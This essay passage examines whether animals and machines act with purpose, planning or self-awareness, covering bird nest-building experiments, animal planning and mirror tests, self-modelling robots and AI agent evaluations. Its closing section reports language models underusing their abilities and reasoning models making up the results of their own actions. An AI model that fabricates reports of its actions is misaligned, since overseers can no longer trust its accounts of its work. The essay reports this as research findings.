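Repeatability is the share of the total variance in a trait that comes from differences between individuals. If nest length has a variance of 1 square centimetre between males and 4 within each male's own nests, its repeatability is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. Walsh, Hansell and colleagues (2010), in *Repeatability of nest morphology in African weaver birds*, found low but statistically significant repeatability of nest shape and size in southern masked weavers, and no significant repeatability in village weavers. They presented this as a test of the common assumption that birds build to a genetic "template"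 and that learning and memory have little influence.

Low repeatability counts against the idea that each male has his own fixed design, but not against a design that all males share. If all males inherited the same template and built nests that deviated from it slightly at random, there would be almost no variance between males, and repeatability would be close to zero.

A stronger claim about the birds' movements has a similar problem. In a University of St Andrews release, *Feathered friends are far from bird-brained*, Patrick Walsh says that males would always repeat the same strategy if genes alone influenced building, and that their variation reveals "a clear role for experience". But a male strictly following inherited rules would still behave differently on a thick twig than on a thin one. The weavers' growing dexterity is better evidence of learning.

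In *Are elaborate bird nests built using simple rules?*, Walsh, Hansell and colleagues (2013) tested whether two explanations that biologists have used for building by ants and termites apply to male southern masked weavers. In one, called stigmergy, cues from the structure determine what the builder does next and when it stops. In the other, the builder performs a stereotyped series of actions. The weavers fit neither explanation, because they went back to work on apparently complete nests even after starting new ones.

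This counts against a chain that ends with a complete nest. It does not show that the males were comparing their nests with a representation, since a nest that matched the representation would need no more work. Cues might also reappear as a nest ages. The Colliases saw male village weavers add fresh green strips to the faded outside of a nest and tuck in loose ends while the female sat on the eggs. Similar cues could have brought Walsh's males back, although his team did not design its observations to test this.

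### Would the bird stop if the nest lost its value?

Psychologists can test more directly whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. They teach it an action that produces the outcome, make the outcome unappealing, and see whether it still performs the action. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed this test, called *outcome devaluation*, with rats at Cambridge in 1981.

In the experiment, rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind whether or not they pressed. With no lever present, the experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free pellets. Both groups learned to avoid the food that had preceded the illness. When the lever was returned, pressing it no longer produced food, so the rats could not discover during the test that it led to something they now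 disliked. Even so, the rats that had learned to avoid the lever's pellets pressed less than those that had learned to avoid the free ones.

A rat that had formed a habit would press as before, because pressing had always led to good food. To press less, a rat had to combine what it knew about the lever with what it had since learned about the pellets. A year later, Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing after he had spoiled the food. An action can therefore start as a way to get an outcome and become a habit, as it did for the professor in Marcus's example, who kept packing lunches for a school that had closed.

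An experimenter could run a similar test on zebra finches. She could let males that have built before enter ready-made nests, and disturb them each time until they avoided the nests. Other males would meet the same disturbance somewhere without a nest. All the males would then get string and an empty site. If the males that had learned to avoid finished nests gathered less string than the others from the start, this would be good evidence that they gathered it for the sake of a nest. If they built as eagerly as the others, the expectation of a nest probably did not guide their building.

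Neither the Colliases nor Walsh's team ran such a test, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Male village weavers tear down nests that no female accepts. This might be because a rejected nest has lost its value for them, but cues from the nest could also explain it. The Colliases found that old, brittle material also makes a male more likely to destroy a nest, as does standing outside it instead of in the ring.

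### Learning from the last nest

Experiments on building material come closer to the devaluation test, because they can show whether birds respond to how well their building has gone. Bailey, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Physical cognition*, gave 24 pairs of zebra finches either stiff or flexible cotton string. In this species, the male chooses the material. Each male had up to 100 pieces to start a nest with, and then chose between the two kinds. Males that had started with flexible string took stiff string in 88 per cent of their first ten choices, while those that had started with stiff string took it in 49 per cent, showing no preference.

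The pairs then built complete nests with either stiff or flexible string. Afterwards the males chose stiff string 89 per cent of the time on average, up from 70 per cent. Stiff string was probably the better material, since males that built a roof needed an average of 469 pieces of it, compared with 800 of the flexible kind. Raising chicks successfully made no difference to this preference, so the finches seem to have learned from building itself.

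The males may have realised that stiff string would get them a roof sooner, but they could also have learned to avoid flexible string without any idea of a roof, because each piece may have sagged or slipped when they put it in place. Experience of flexible string cannot be the whole explanation, since males that built whole nests with stiff string increased their preference for it about as much as the others. Young males also preferred stiff string for their first nest, whichever kind they had handled while growing up.

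Male zebra finches choose pieces that fit the nest they are building, so researchers tested whether males are better than females at judging what fits through what. The birds had to pull food trays through gaps of the right size. *No Sex‐Differences in Learning Trap‐Gap Problems in Zebra Finches* (2025) found no difference in how males and females learned the task. The ability males use to choose nest material may therefore be a general one.

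Raising chicks affects which colour of string zebra finches choose for their nests. *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, a 2025 review, reports that finches made to build with a colour they disliked came to prefer it if that nest produced live young. They also learn to avoid material that takes more effort to build with. Like a rat's habit, a colour preference could grow stronger simply because something good happened after the bird used that colour, so the finch need not have thought of the string as a way of getting chicks.

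In wild blue tits, the effects of a breeding attempt can last until the following spring. In *The role of personal reproductive experience on nest building*, Chapman, Edwards and colleagues (2026) compared 111 nests in St Andrews with the ones the same females had built the year before. Females that had fledged at least one chick were more likely to reduce the amount of fur and feathers in their next nest than females that had failed. Females that had failed were more likely to move to another nestbox, and those that changed their nest design tended to do better.

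So something about last year's attempt influences a female's decisions almost a year later. She might remember the old nest and what happened to it, or she might only have a changed tendency to gather feathers. Since nobody randomly assigned the birds to succeed or fail, differences in health or territory might also explain part of the pattern.

### Copying and local styles

Birds also learn about nests from one another. According to *Social learning in nest-building birds*, male zebra finches building for the first time copied the colour of material used by familiar birds, but not by strangers. The 2025 review reports that finches can learn what material to use just by looking at a nest. A finished nest can therefore influence how they build, though perhaps only by giving them a preference for a colour.

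Self, Camacho-Alpízar and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches*, tested whether males would give up their own colour preference to follow a majority. They first measured how much time each of 77 males spent with blue and with yellow string. Each male and his mate then spent about two and a half days between the cages of four other pairs, whose nests were all of one colour or a mixture. When the males were then given both colours, those with weak preferences tended to adopt the majority's colour, while those with strong preferences resisted. Many had noticed the majority's colour, since they touched it first, but still built with their own.

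Whole groups may have building styles too. White-browed sparrow-weavers in the Kalahari Desert live in groups that together build a breeding nest and several roosts, which are U-shaped grass tubes for sleeping. *Architectural traditions in the structures built by cooperative weaver birds* (Tello-Ramos, Harper and colleagues, 2024) found that groups only a few metres apart built differently and kept their styles from year to year, even when birds joined from other groups. Weather, tree height, body size and genetic relatedness did not explain the differences.

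Scientific American's *These Bird Nests Show Signs of an Architectural ‘Culture’* reports that the study covered more than 400 structures from 43 groups, and that the groups differed most in tube length. María Tello-Ramos told the magazine that her team had not yet tested cultural transmission by experiment. Christina Riehl, an evolutionary biologist at Princeton, was not persuaded that the data rule out a genetic explanation, and pointed out that the team lacked good genetic information on every bird.

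Even if the styles spread by learning, the birds in a group need not share an idea of the right length. The Colliases lengthened an entrance tube just by supplying loose ends. If newcomers learned to leave the rim a little rougher or smoother, or added to what was already there, a group could keep its style without any bird representing the right length. An experimenter could test this by shortening or lengthening a half-built tube and checking whether the finished tube was the group's usual length.

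### What the builder has to register about itself

There is strong evidence that birds learn to choose and handle material, but weaker evidence that they learn the overall form of the nest, which the isolated weaverbird produced without having seen a nest. The evidence that birds represent goals is best on the smallest scale, where a male seems to know what sort of strip he is looking for and to try again when one won't hold. No experiment described so far has to be explained by a representation of the whole nest, and the 30-centimetre tube is evidence against one, at least for that part. A devaluation test could still provide evidence that the nest is a goal, because a bird might build by local cues and yet stop if it no longer wanted a nest.

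On the feedback view, the weaverbird has many purposes, such as fastening a strip or closing a gap that lets in light, but a finished nest may not be one of them. Those who think a purpose must matter to its owner can say that the work matters to him whether or not he has a finished nest in mind, but they would find it harder to say that the nest itself is his purpose.

An egg chamber has to fit the bird, but the builder can get the size right without being aware of its own size. The Colliases found that a male does this by keeping his feet on the ring and pushing the wall out as far as his beak will reach. Males without a tree sometimes wove a round mat into the side of the cage, and its edge marked how far they could reach from the perch. In the same way, a child making a snow angel produces a figure of the right width without knowing how long her arms are.

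A male registers his position relative to the nest. He stands so that the ring tilts towards him, and all five times the Colliases swung the twig back to reverse the tilt, he faced the other way on his next visit. DeGrazia could count this as bodily self-awareness, but a robot arm also tracks its own position.

There is even less evidence of temporal self-awareness. A blue tit that changes her nest after a bad year has learned from her past, but she need not remember herself in it. Similarly, a man who once fell ill after eating oysters may dislike their smell long after he has forgotten the dinner. None of these experiments gave a bird a chance to show reflective self-consciousness by questioning whether to build.

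## Planning and self-awareness in other animals

A weaverbird building its nest can usually see where the next strip will go. Psychologists have tested whether animals plan by looking for cases where an animal prepares for something it cannot see or does not yet need. Others have tested self-awareness by checking whether animals recognise themselves, take account of their own bodies, or know whether they remember something. If planning depends on self-awareness, animals that plan should also do well on these tests.

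### Acting for a need that one does not feel

*Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis as the claim that non-human animals cannot anticipate and prepare for a future event if it involves a need they do not have at the time. Humans can, for example, pack a sandwich for the evening just after eating lunch. Squirrels burying nuts in autumn are not a counterexample, because they may be responding to shorter days without any idea of winter.

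In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge tested the hypothesis on western scrub-jays, which hide food and return for it later. According to *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008), the team housed eight jays in cages with three rooms in a row. Each evening the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not store. They had no food overnight, and in the morning they spent two hours in one of the end rooms. One of these rooms always contained breakfast and the other never did. After three mornings in each, the jays received whole pine nuts that they could bury in trays of sand in either end room. They stored three times as many in the room without breakfast.

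The jays might only have learned to associate that room with hunger. So in a second experiment they got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to store each food in the room that usually lacked it.

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) discusses two ways to explain such results without planning. A jay that digs up food may remember burying it there and learn that this was a good thing to do. This could explain why jays in other experiments stored a food for later even after eating their fill of it, because those birds stored and recovered food several times. It can't explain Raby's results, since her jays had only one chance to store food in each experiment. But jays may also tend to store a food wherever they have not been finding it. This would spread out their supplies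 and protect them from thieves, and it doesn't require the birds to think about the next day. Together, the two explanations cover all the published results.

Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment to separate planning from the tendency to spread food. Suppose a room had food on a jay's first visit, none on its second and food on its third. A jay that spreads its supplies should store little there, because the room has usually had food. A jay that has noticed the alternation should store more there, because the room will be empty next time. The nine Eurasian jays tested distributed their food about evenly among the rooms, which matched neither prediction.

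Results from other species are mixed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review of research on the crow family, reports that Canada jays did not repeat the scrub-jays' performance. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that squirrel monkeys passed a test of preparing for a need they did not yet have, while rats and rhesus macaques seemed to fail it.

### Tools saved for later

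Jays may have evolved special skills for storing food, so success with food might not show a general ability to plan. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore tested ravens on tasks they do not normally face in the wild. Five hand-raised birds took part, four in each task. They learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, or to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Later, with neither the box nor the person in sight, they chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. In some experiments the tray also held a small treat they could eat at once.

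| Delay before the object was useful | Treat on the tray | Trials in which ravens chose the stone | Trials in which ravens chose the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| none | yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens usually went on to use what they had chosen, although one female found a way to open the box without a stone. Kabadayi and Osvath give two main reasons for calling this planning. All the birds chose the useful object on their first trial, before they could have learned that saving it would earn a reward. They also chose it over the treat more often when they could use it immediately, which suggests that they took the delay into account.

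Critics, including the psychologist Jonathan Redshaw, replied that the ravens may simply have liked the stone and the cap, which they had learned to associate with food. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, says that the report does not demonstrate planning. A 2018 study of children provides some evidence for this objection. The children saw a problem and later chose between two objects they valued, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they remembered the problem. So a child, and perhaps a raven, can pass the usual test by picking a favourite object.

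Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, worked out how a bottle cap could become so attractive. In his model, an animal learns the value of seeing something from the value of what comes next. Leaving out a small cost for each action, the rule is:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what came next − old value)

Lind gave the food a fixed value of 6 and the small treat a value of 2. In training, a raven sees the cap and takes it, then sees the person, hands over the cap and gets the food. Suppose the cap and the person both start at 0. After one trial the person is worth 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The cap is still worth 0, because the person was worth nothing when the raven took it. After two trials the person is worth 2.16 and the cap 0.24. After 35 trials, the number the ravens had with the caps, the cap is worth about 5.98. A similar rule governs how strongly the raven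 tends to take the cap, so it will usually choose the cap over the treat.

Lind put 500 simulated animals through the ravens' training and tests. They did well at first, less well when the tray held a treat and they had to wait, and almost perfectly when there was no wait. The real ravens followed the same pattern, though they did better with the stone than the model predicted. Lind's results weaken both arguments that the ravens planned. The cap had become valuable before the first test, and in the experiment without a delay, the birds got food straight after every correct choice. The simulated animals had no ability to imagine future events. The ravens may still have imagined them, but their choices are not good evidence that they did.

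New Caledonian crows have faced a harder test. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) was a collaboration between researchers who had disagreed about earlier experiments. They taught crows to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to open a box and a hook to work a dispenser. They then taught the birds a sequence of events using only the tube. A crow saw the tube with food in it, chose one of five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and could return to the tube after another ten minutes.

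In the test, the crow saw either the box or the dispenser instead of the tube. The stick, stone and hook had all helped it get food before, the stick most recently. A crow that chose the object with the highest learned value should therefore have taken the stick. Nine crows began the training and four reached the test. Choosing at random would give about 2 correct choices in 10. One crow made 9 correct choices, two made 7 and one made 3.

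Three crows therefore matched the tool to what they had seen. But a crow might take a stone because it remembers the box and has learned that stones go with boxes, without expecting to use the stone. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out associative learning. They suggest removing or destroying the box while the crow watches. If the crow then took a piece of apple instead of the stone, this would be much better evidence that it had been choosing tools for future use.

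The ravens and crows presumably also wanted the food when they chose the tool, so they weren't preparing for a need they didn't currently feel. This weakens Zentall's use of the ravens' success as evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which says that animals can't prepare for such needs.

### Remembering what one has done

The commuter packs her sandwich partly because she remembers being hungry on yesterday's train. Animals can learn from the past, but as Zentall points out, a rat may know that pressing a lever produces food without remembering that it ever pressed one. Similarly, most people know that Paris is in France but cannot remember learning it.

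Zentall and others tested whether pigeons remember their own actions by asking them an unexpected question. They first trained pigeons to choose a red light if they had just pecked at some lines, and a green one if they had held back. The pigeons then saw a yellow light that was always followed by food. Pigeons tend to peck at such a light even though they don't have to. When the red and green lights unexpectedly appeared afterwards, the birds tended to choose the one that matched whether they had pecked.

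The pigeons had no reason to expect the question, so they are unlikely to have prepared an answer and must have kept some record of what they had just done. The experiment provides some evidence that they remembered their own actions, but little evidence of temporal self-awareness, because the interval was short and an animal could keep a record of its movements without having a sense of its past.

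### Marks and mirrors

The best-known test of self-awareness in animals is the mirror mark test, which the American psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. He gave chimpanzees a mirror for several days. At first they reacted to the reflection as if it were another chimpanzee, but later they used it to pick food from their teeth and look at parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put red dye above one eye and on one ear. When they woke up, they touched the marks much more often in front of the mirror than without it. Chimpanzees that had never lived with a mirror did not do this.

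*The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, a review, also credits dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and house crows with recognising themselves. The magpies attracted attention because they were the first animals other than mammals to pass the mirror test. In *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008) reported that some magpies moved about in front of the mirror as if testing it, and that marked birds tried to reach the mark.

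That result is now in doubt. The marks were coloured stickers, which a bird may feel on its feathers and try to remove without learning anything from the mirror. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014) gave the same test to jackdaws and questioned the use of stickers on birds in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*. In 2020 Manuel Soler's group repeated the experiment with magpies and found no evidence that they recognised themselves.

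The evidence that the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, recognises itself in a mirror has become stronger. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, so they notice small spots. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019) explains that this makes their response to a mark easier to interpret. A wrasse that took its reflection for another fish with a parasite should bite the mirror, but three of the four marked fish instead scraped their own throats against a surface in the tank.

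*Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, a commentary from the same year, found this hard to interpret, partly because fish cannot touch a mark as a chimpanzee can. Further experiments resolved some of the doubts. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) put a brown mark on the throats of 14 more wrasse. All 14 scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. They did not do so with blue or green marks, which look less like parasites. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), all ten fish passed the mark test. Fish that had passed were less aggressive towards a photograph of themselves than towards one of a stranger.

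To pass the mirror test, an animal has to connect what it sees in the mirror with its own body. Rowlands calls this reflective self-awareness. It is far from reflective self-consciousness. A man who sees toothpaste on his chin and wipes it off has recognised himself without considering his aims or reasons.

Failing the test is even harder to interpret. The wrasse that ignored a blue mark may have recognised themselves and not cared about the mark. Kraft, Forštová and colleagues (2017), in *No evidence for self-recognition in a small passerine, the great tit*, found no sign of self-recognition in great tits, which are known for solving problems. Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species*, found none in ravens, carrion crows or azure-winged magpies. New Caledonian crows, according to *Investigating Behavioral Responses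 to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, did not use their reflections to inspect themselves, though they did use a mirror to find food. Pigeons do not pass without training. They learned to peck at marks on their bodies when researchers rewarded them with food, but they may have learned only the behaviour, without recognising themselves.

### Stepping off the mat

Other tests depend less on vision and on an interest in spots. In one, an animal stands on a mat and has to pick up an object fixed to the mat. The animal can't succeed until it realises that its own weight is holding the mat down. Many one-year-old children keep pulling on the object while still standing on the mat.

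Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik gave this problem to Asian elephants in 2017. Each elephant stood on a mat and had to hand a stick to a person. The elephants usually stepped off the mat when the stick was tied to it, but seldom when the stick was loose. In 2021 a group in Budapest tried a similar test with dogs, using a toy. A dog might leave the mat just because it can't pull the toy free, so the researchers also tested the dogs with the toy fixed to the ground. The dogs left the mat more often, and sooner, when the toy was attached to the mat than when it was attached to the ground.

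Dogs generally fail the mirror test, yet they seem to know when their own bodies are in the way. DeGrazia would call this bodily self-awareness. A dog could also learn from the tug under its paws that pulling does not work while it stands there, which would require it to register its body but not to think about it. On either explanation, the experiment gives some evidence that dogs have minimal self-awareness.

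### Knowing whether one remembers

Robert Hampton, who later criticised the raven experiments, published a test of memory in rhesus macaques in 2001. A monkey saw a picture on a screen. After a delay, it could choose on most trials whether to take a memory test, and on the others it had to take it. It got a peanut for picking out the right picture, nothing for a mistake, and a less attractive food pellet for declining the test.

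Both monkeys that Hampton tested were more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they had no choice. They also declined the test more often when he had shown them no picture. They therefore seemed to respond to whether they remembered, even before trying to answer. Pigeons did not show this ability in similar experiments, even though they can report whether they have just pecked.

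Chimpanzees also behave as if they can tell when they are guessing. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees pick one of two cups that might contain food, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted the certain reward more often if they had not seen where the food went. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* found that apes also looked for more information when new evidence conflicted with equally strong evidence they had seen before.

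An animal can use its uncertainty in this way without having a concept of uncertainty. A walker on ice slows down because her footing feels insecure, and she can do this without thinking about her state of mind. The macaques' behaviour depends on something about their own memories, but this alone does not show that they think of those memories as their own.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

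For Korsgaard, reflective self-consciousness involves asking whether something that seems to be a reason really is one. The experiments that come closest so far to testing this in other animals are in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025). A chimpanzee got evidence that food was in one of two places, chose that place, then got evidence for the other place and could choose again. The evidence could be strong, such as seeing the food, or weak, such as hearing a box rattle. The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice if the new evidence was weaker and switch if it was stronger.

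An animal could do this by following whichever sign of food was stronger. The more interesting experiment undercut the original evidence without giving any for the alternative. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a version with 22 chimpanzees. In one condition, an animal saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that place. The experimenter then revealed that it was a picture of an apple on a screen. In another, the animal heard a rattle, and the experimenter then took out a stone that could have caused it. In comparison trials, the experimenter revealed a clear screen or a leaf, which gave the chimpanzee no reason to doubt what it had seen or heard. The chimpanzees switched to the other place significantly more often when the discovery undermined the evidence.

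Hanna Schleihauf, who led the research, told ScienceAlert that being reflective means being aware of why one holds a belief, and that these results are evidence of such awareness. Other animals may lack it. *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025) reports that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs respond to unreliability unselectively, though to different degrees.

However, a chimpanzee could perhaps pass by thinking about the stone rather than its own belief. Suppose a man hears tapping, assumes somebody is at the door, and then sees a branch knocking against the window. He stops expecting a visitor because the branch explains the noise, without having to think about what he believed or why. The chimpanzee may similarly conclude that the stone made the rattle, and so have no more reason to expect food in one place than in the other. This would still be impressive reasoning about causes.

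The 2026 abstract also describes a new experiment in which a competitor chose the opposite place. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the competitor had strong evidence and they had none than when it was the other way round, even if they could not see the competitor's evidence. The result was only just statistically significant (*p* = .043). It suggests that chimpanzees keep track of who has seen what, which would be a step towards comparing their own grounds with somebody else's. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Schleihauf says that people are special because they give and ask for reasons, and chimpanzees did neither in this experiment.

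All these experiments concern where the food is, and none gave a chimpanzee an occasion to ask whether the food was worth having. Similarly, a person who checks the train times twice is careful about her beliefs, but she hasn't yet asked whether she should make the journey.

### Which abilities go together

| Test | Animals that passed | Animals that did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Storing food for a later need | western scrub-jays, Eurasian jays in some experiments | Canada jays |
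| Saving a tool or token | ravens, great apes, three of four New Caledonian crows | monkeys |
| Finding a mark with a mirror | chimpanzees, dolphins, Asian elephants, house crows, cleaner wrasse; magpies in 2008 | ravens, carrion crows, great tits, dogs; magpies in 2020 |
| Stepping off a mat to lift it | Asian elephants, dogs | many one-year-old children |
| Declining a memory test when unsure | rhesus macaques | pigeons |
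| Dropping a belief when its evidence is undercut | chimpanzees | no comparable result for dogs or pigs |

An animal can have some of these abilities without others. Ravens save tools but do not recognise themselves in mirrors. Cleaner wrasse do recognise themselves, though nobody has shown that they save tools. Macaques can tell when they have forgotten something, yet they seemed to fail at preparing for a need they did not have at the time. Browning and Veit's advice to ask in which ways an animal is self-aware fits this pattern much better than a single scale of self-awareness would.

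These results count against the claim that purpose requires reflective self-consciousness, unless its defenders deny that most of these animals have purposes. A crow that ignores a stick and carries a stone to the next compartment is pursuing a particular outcome, even if associative learning explains how it came to do so. There is no evidence that it can examine its reasons. The same is true of the rats that pressed less for food they had learned to avoid, though their task was much simpler.

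The weaker claim, that purpose requires minimal self-awareness, is harder to test. Refuting it would require an animal that pursued goals without registering its own body at all, and such an animal could hardly move about. Ravens and dogs fail the mirror test, but this doesn't refute the claim, because passing requires more than minimal self-awareness and the results depend on what an animal notices and cares about.

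An animal needs some temporal self-awareness to have a project, and the jays and crows provide disputed evidence of this over periods of minutes or a night. Their behaviour was also much simpler than the planning Bratman describes. The crow made one choice in a sequence that people had arranged, whereas the builder has to work out her own sequence and fit the windows, the budget and the job offer into it. No animal in these experiments gave up a long undertaking because it was no longer worthwhile.

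An experimenter could look for something closer to a project by giving apes a task that took several days of preparation, then offering them something better that they could get only by abandoning the task. An ape that stopped preparing would show that it could give up a distant goal. The experimenter would still find it hard to tell whether the ape had judged the goal not worth pursuing or had merely come to want something else more.

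## Whether more complex machines could meet each standard

Engineers can record each step of a machine's computation, change one and run it again, whereas an experimenter who watches an ape give up a long task cannot look inside the ape to find out why. Being able to do this makes the taught-path robot an easy case, since it only replays joint angles that an operator recorded. It helps less with newer machines, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

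### Welding robots that learn

These numbers are the weights of a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules. To train one to find seams, they can collect images of metal parts on which people have marked the seam. A training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the network's output moves closer to the marks. If training goes well, the network also finds seams on parts not in the collection.

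Factories already use machine-learning systems. Path Robotics, a company in Ohio, sells welding cells that scan each part, find its seams and plan the torch's path, so nobody has to teach the robot where to weld. Novarc Technologies in Vancouver makes pipe-welding robots whose software monitors the pool of molten metal through a camera and adjusts the torch. A robot that combined these abilities would leave far fewer decisions to people than the seam tracker does, but people would still make many of them.

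| What has to be settled | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Which parts to join, and what for | the customer and the designer |
| What counts as a good weld | engineers, and the people who marked the training images |
| Where the seam is on this part | the network, from the scan |
| The torch's path and angle | planning software, within limits that engineers set |
| Current and speed at each moment | the software, within a range that people have approved |
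| When to stop making this part | the factory |

The camera pointed at the molten pool matters on the feedback view. A seam tracker keeps its torch over the seam but does not respond to the weld itself. A robot that slows down when the pool becomes too narrow corrects for something much closer to a sound weld. It still doesn't correct for everything its owner wants, because some cracks form hours later, after the camera has moved on to another part.

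Learning also makes it harder to say what the goal is. Suppose the training images came from a factory where the fitters always chalked a line beside the seam. The network might have learned to find chalk, and nobody would notice until a customer chalked a stock number on a panel and the robot welded along it. The engineers did not intend this goal, just as the makers of Rosenblueth and Wiener's misdirected weapon did not intend its goal. But a goal learned by accident can matter as little to the machine as one that an engineer programmed.

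### Robots that model their own bodies

A welding robot's program usually contains a description of the arm that engineers supplied. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that had to work out its own structure. Its program listed the parts but not how they fitted together. The robot learned this in a cycle:

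1. It makes a movement, at random to begin with, and records how its body tilts.
2. The software generates several candidate models, which are simulated bodies that would have tilted in roughly the same way.
3. It looks for a movement about which the candidates disagree, and the robot makes that movement. The result counts against some of the candidates.
4. After several rounds, the software tries out ways of walking on the best model, and the robot performs the most promising one.

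When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot's sensor readings no longer fitted the model of its body. The software generated new candidate models, settled on one with a shorter leg, and found a different gait for it.

Later work replaced the tilt sensors with a camera. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson filmed a moving robot arm with a single ordinary camera. Neural networks learned from the video to predict which parts of space the arm would fill at any setting of its joints. These predictions served as a model of the arm, on which planning software could test a movement before the arm made it. The system could also detect a change such as a bend in the arm, update the model and adjust the arm's movements.

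These robots pass a demanding test of goal-directed behaviour. The four-legged robot is a very strong example of plasticity, because it still moves forward using a gait that no engineer had worked out for its damaged body. But the researchers chose this outcome by programming the search to favour gaits that moved the robot forward. If they had favoured gaits that turned it on the spot, the robot would have used the same self-model to find those.

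Having a self-model does not by itself make a robot aware of itself. Suppose a technician switches the camera to an identical arm in the next room that is receiving the same commands. The networks would learn just as well, and nothing in the model would be different. It is a model of the robot's body because of how someone connected the camera and the motors. The shopper watching the security screen was likewise looking at himself before he realised it.

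People can also be wrong about their bodies. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter hides a person's hand and strokes it in time with a rubber hand that the person can see, and many people start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Their sense of ownership is mistaken, but there is no evidence that the robot has such a sense.

A defender might reply that minimal self-awareness requires only registering one's body as one's own, and that a cat's nerves are a kind of wiring too. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness as the abilities to process, store and use information for goal-directed action. On this definition, the Columbia arm has some awareness of its own shape. But Meertens and her co-authors chose the definition so that they could compare machines without deciding whether any of them is conscious, and they say that it involves no unified subject.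 Experiments can show whether a self-model guides a robot's recovery from damage, but whether that is enough for self-awareness depends on whether the word requires a subject who is aware.

### How long a task an agent can complete

A language-model agent has no body to model, but it can pursue a much wider range of goals than a robot arm. The language model produces text a piece at a time. A surrounding program carries out any commands in the text, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the results to the model's input. The model then continues, often for hundreds of steps.

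METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, though a correction in March lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. By May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

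An agent with a 16-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though it may not work for that long itself. To complete even some of these tasks, it has to recover from errors and try another approach when one fails, which is what persistence and plasticity require. It is much less clear how hard an agent tries.

### How far models pursue the goal they receive

An agent may do badly because it lacks an ability or because it does not fully use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They compared a model's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

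goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was inaccurate. The researchers tested each model's measuring skill separately, on a single block. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 centimetres but reaches only 16, its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5.

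They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times per model for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then continued without doing so.

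A model that stops measuring early may be careless, or it may be doing less work on the tower to keep its answer short. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers also train models to give short answers and finish promptly. The study measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. It used models from early 2025 or before, and the researchers had to exclude those that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions.

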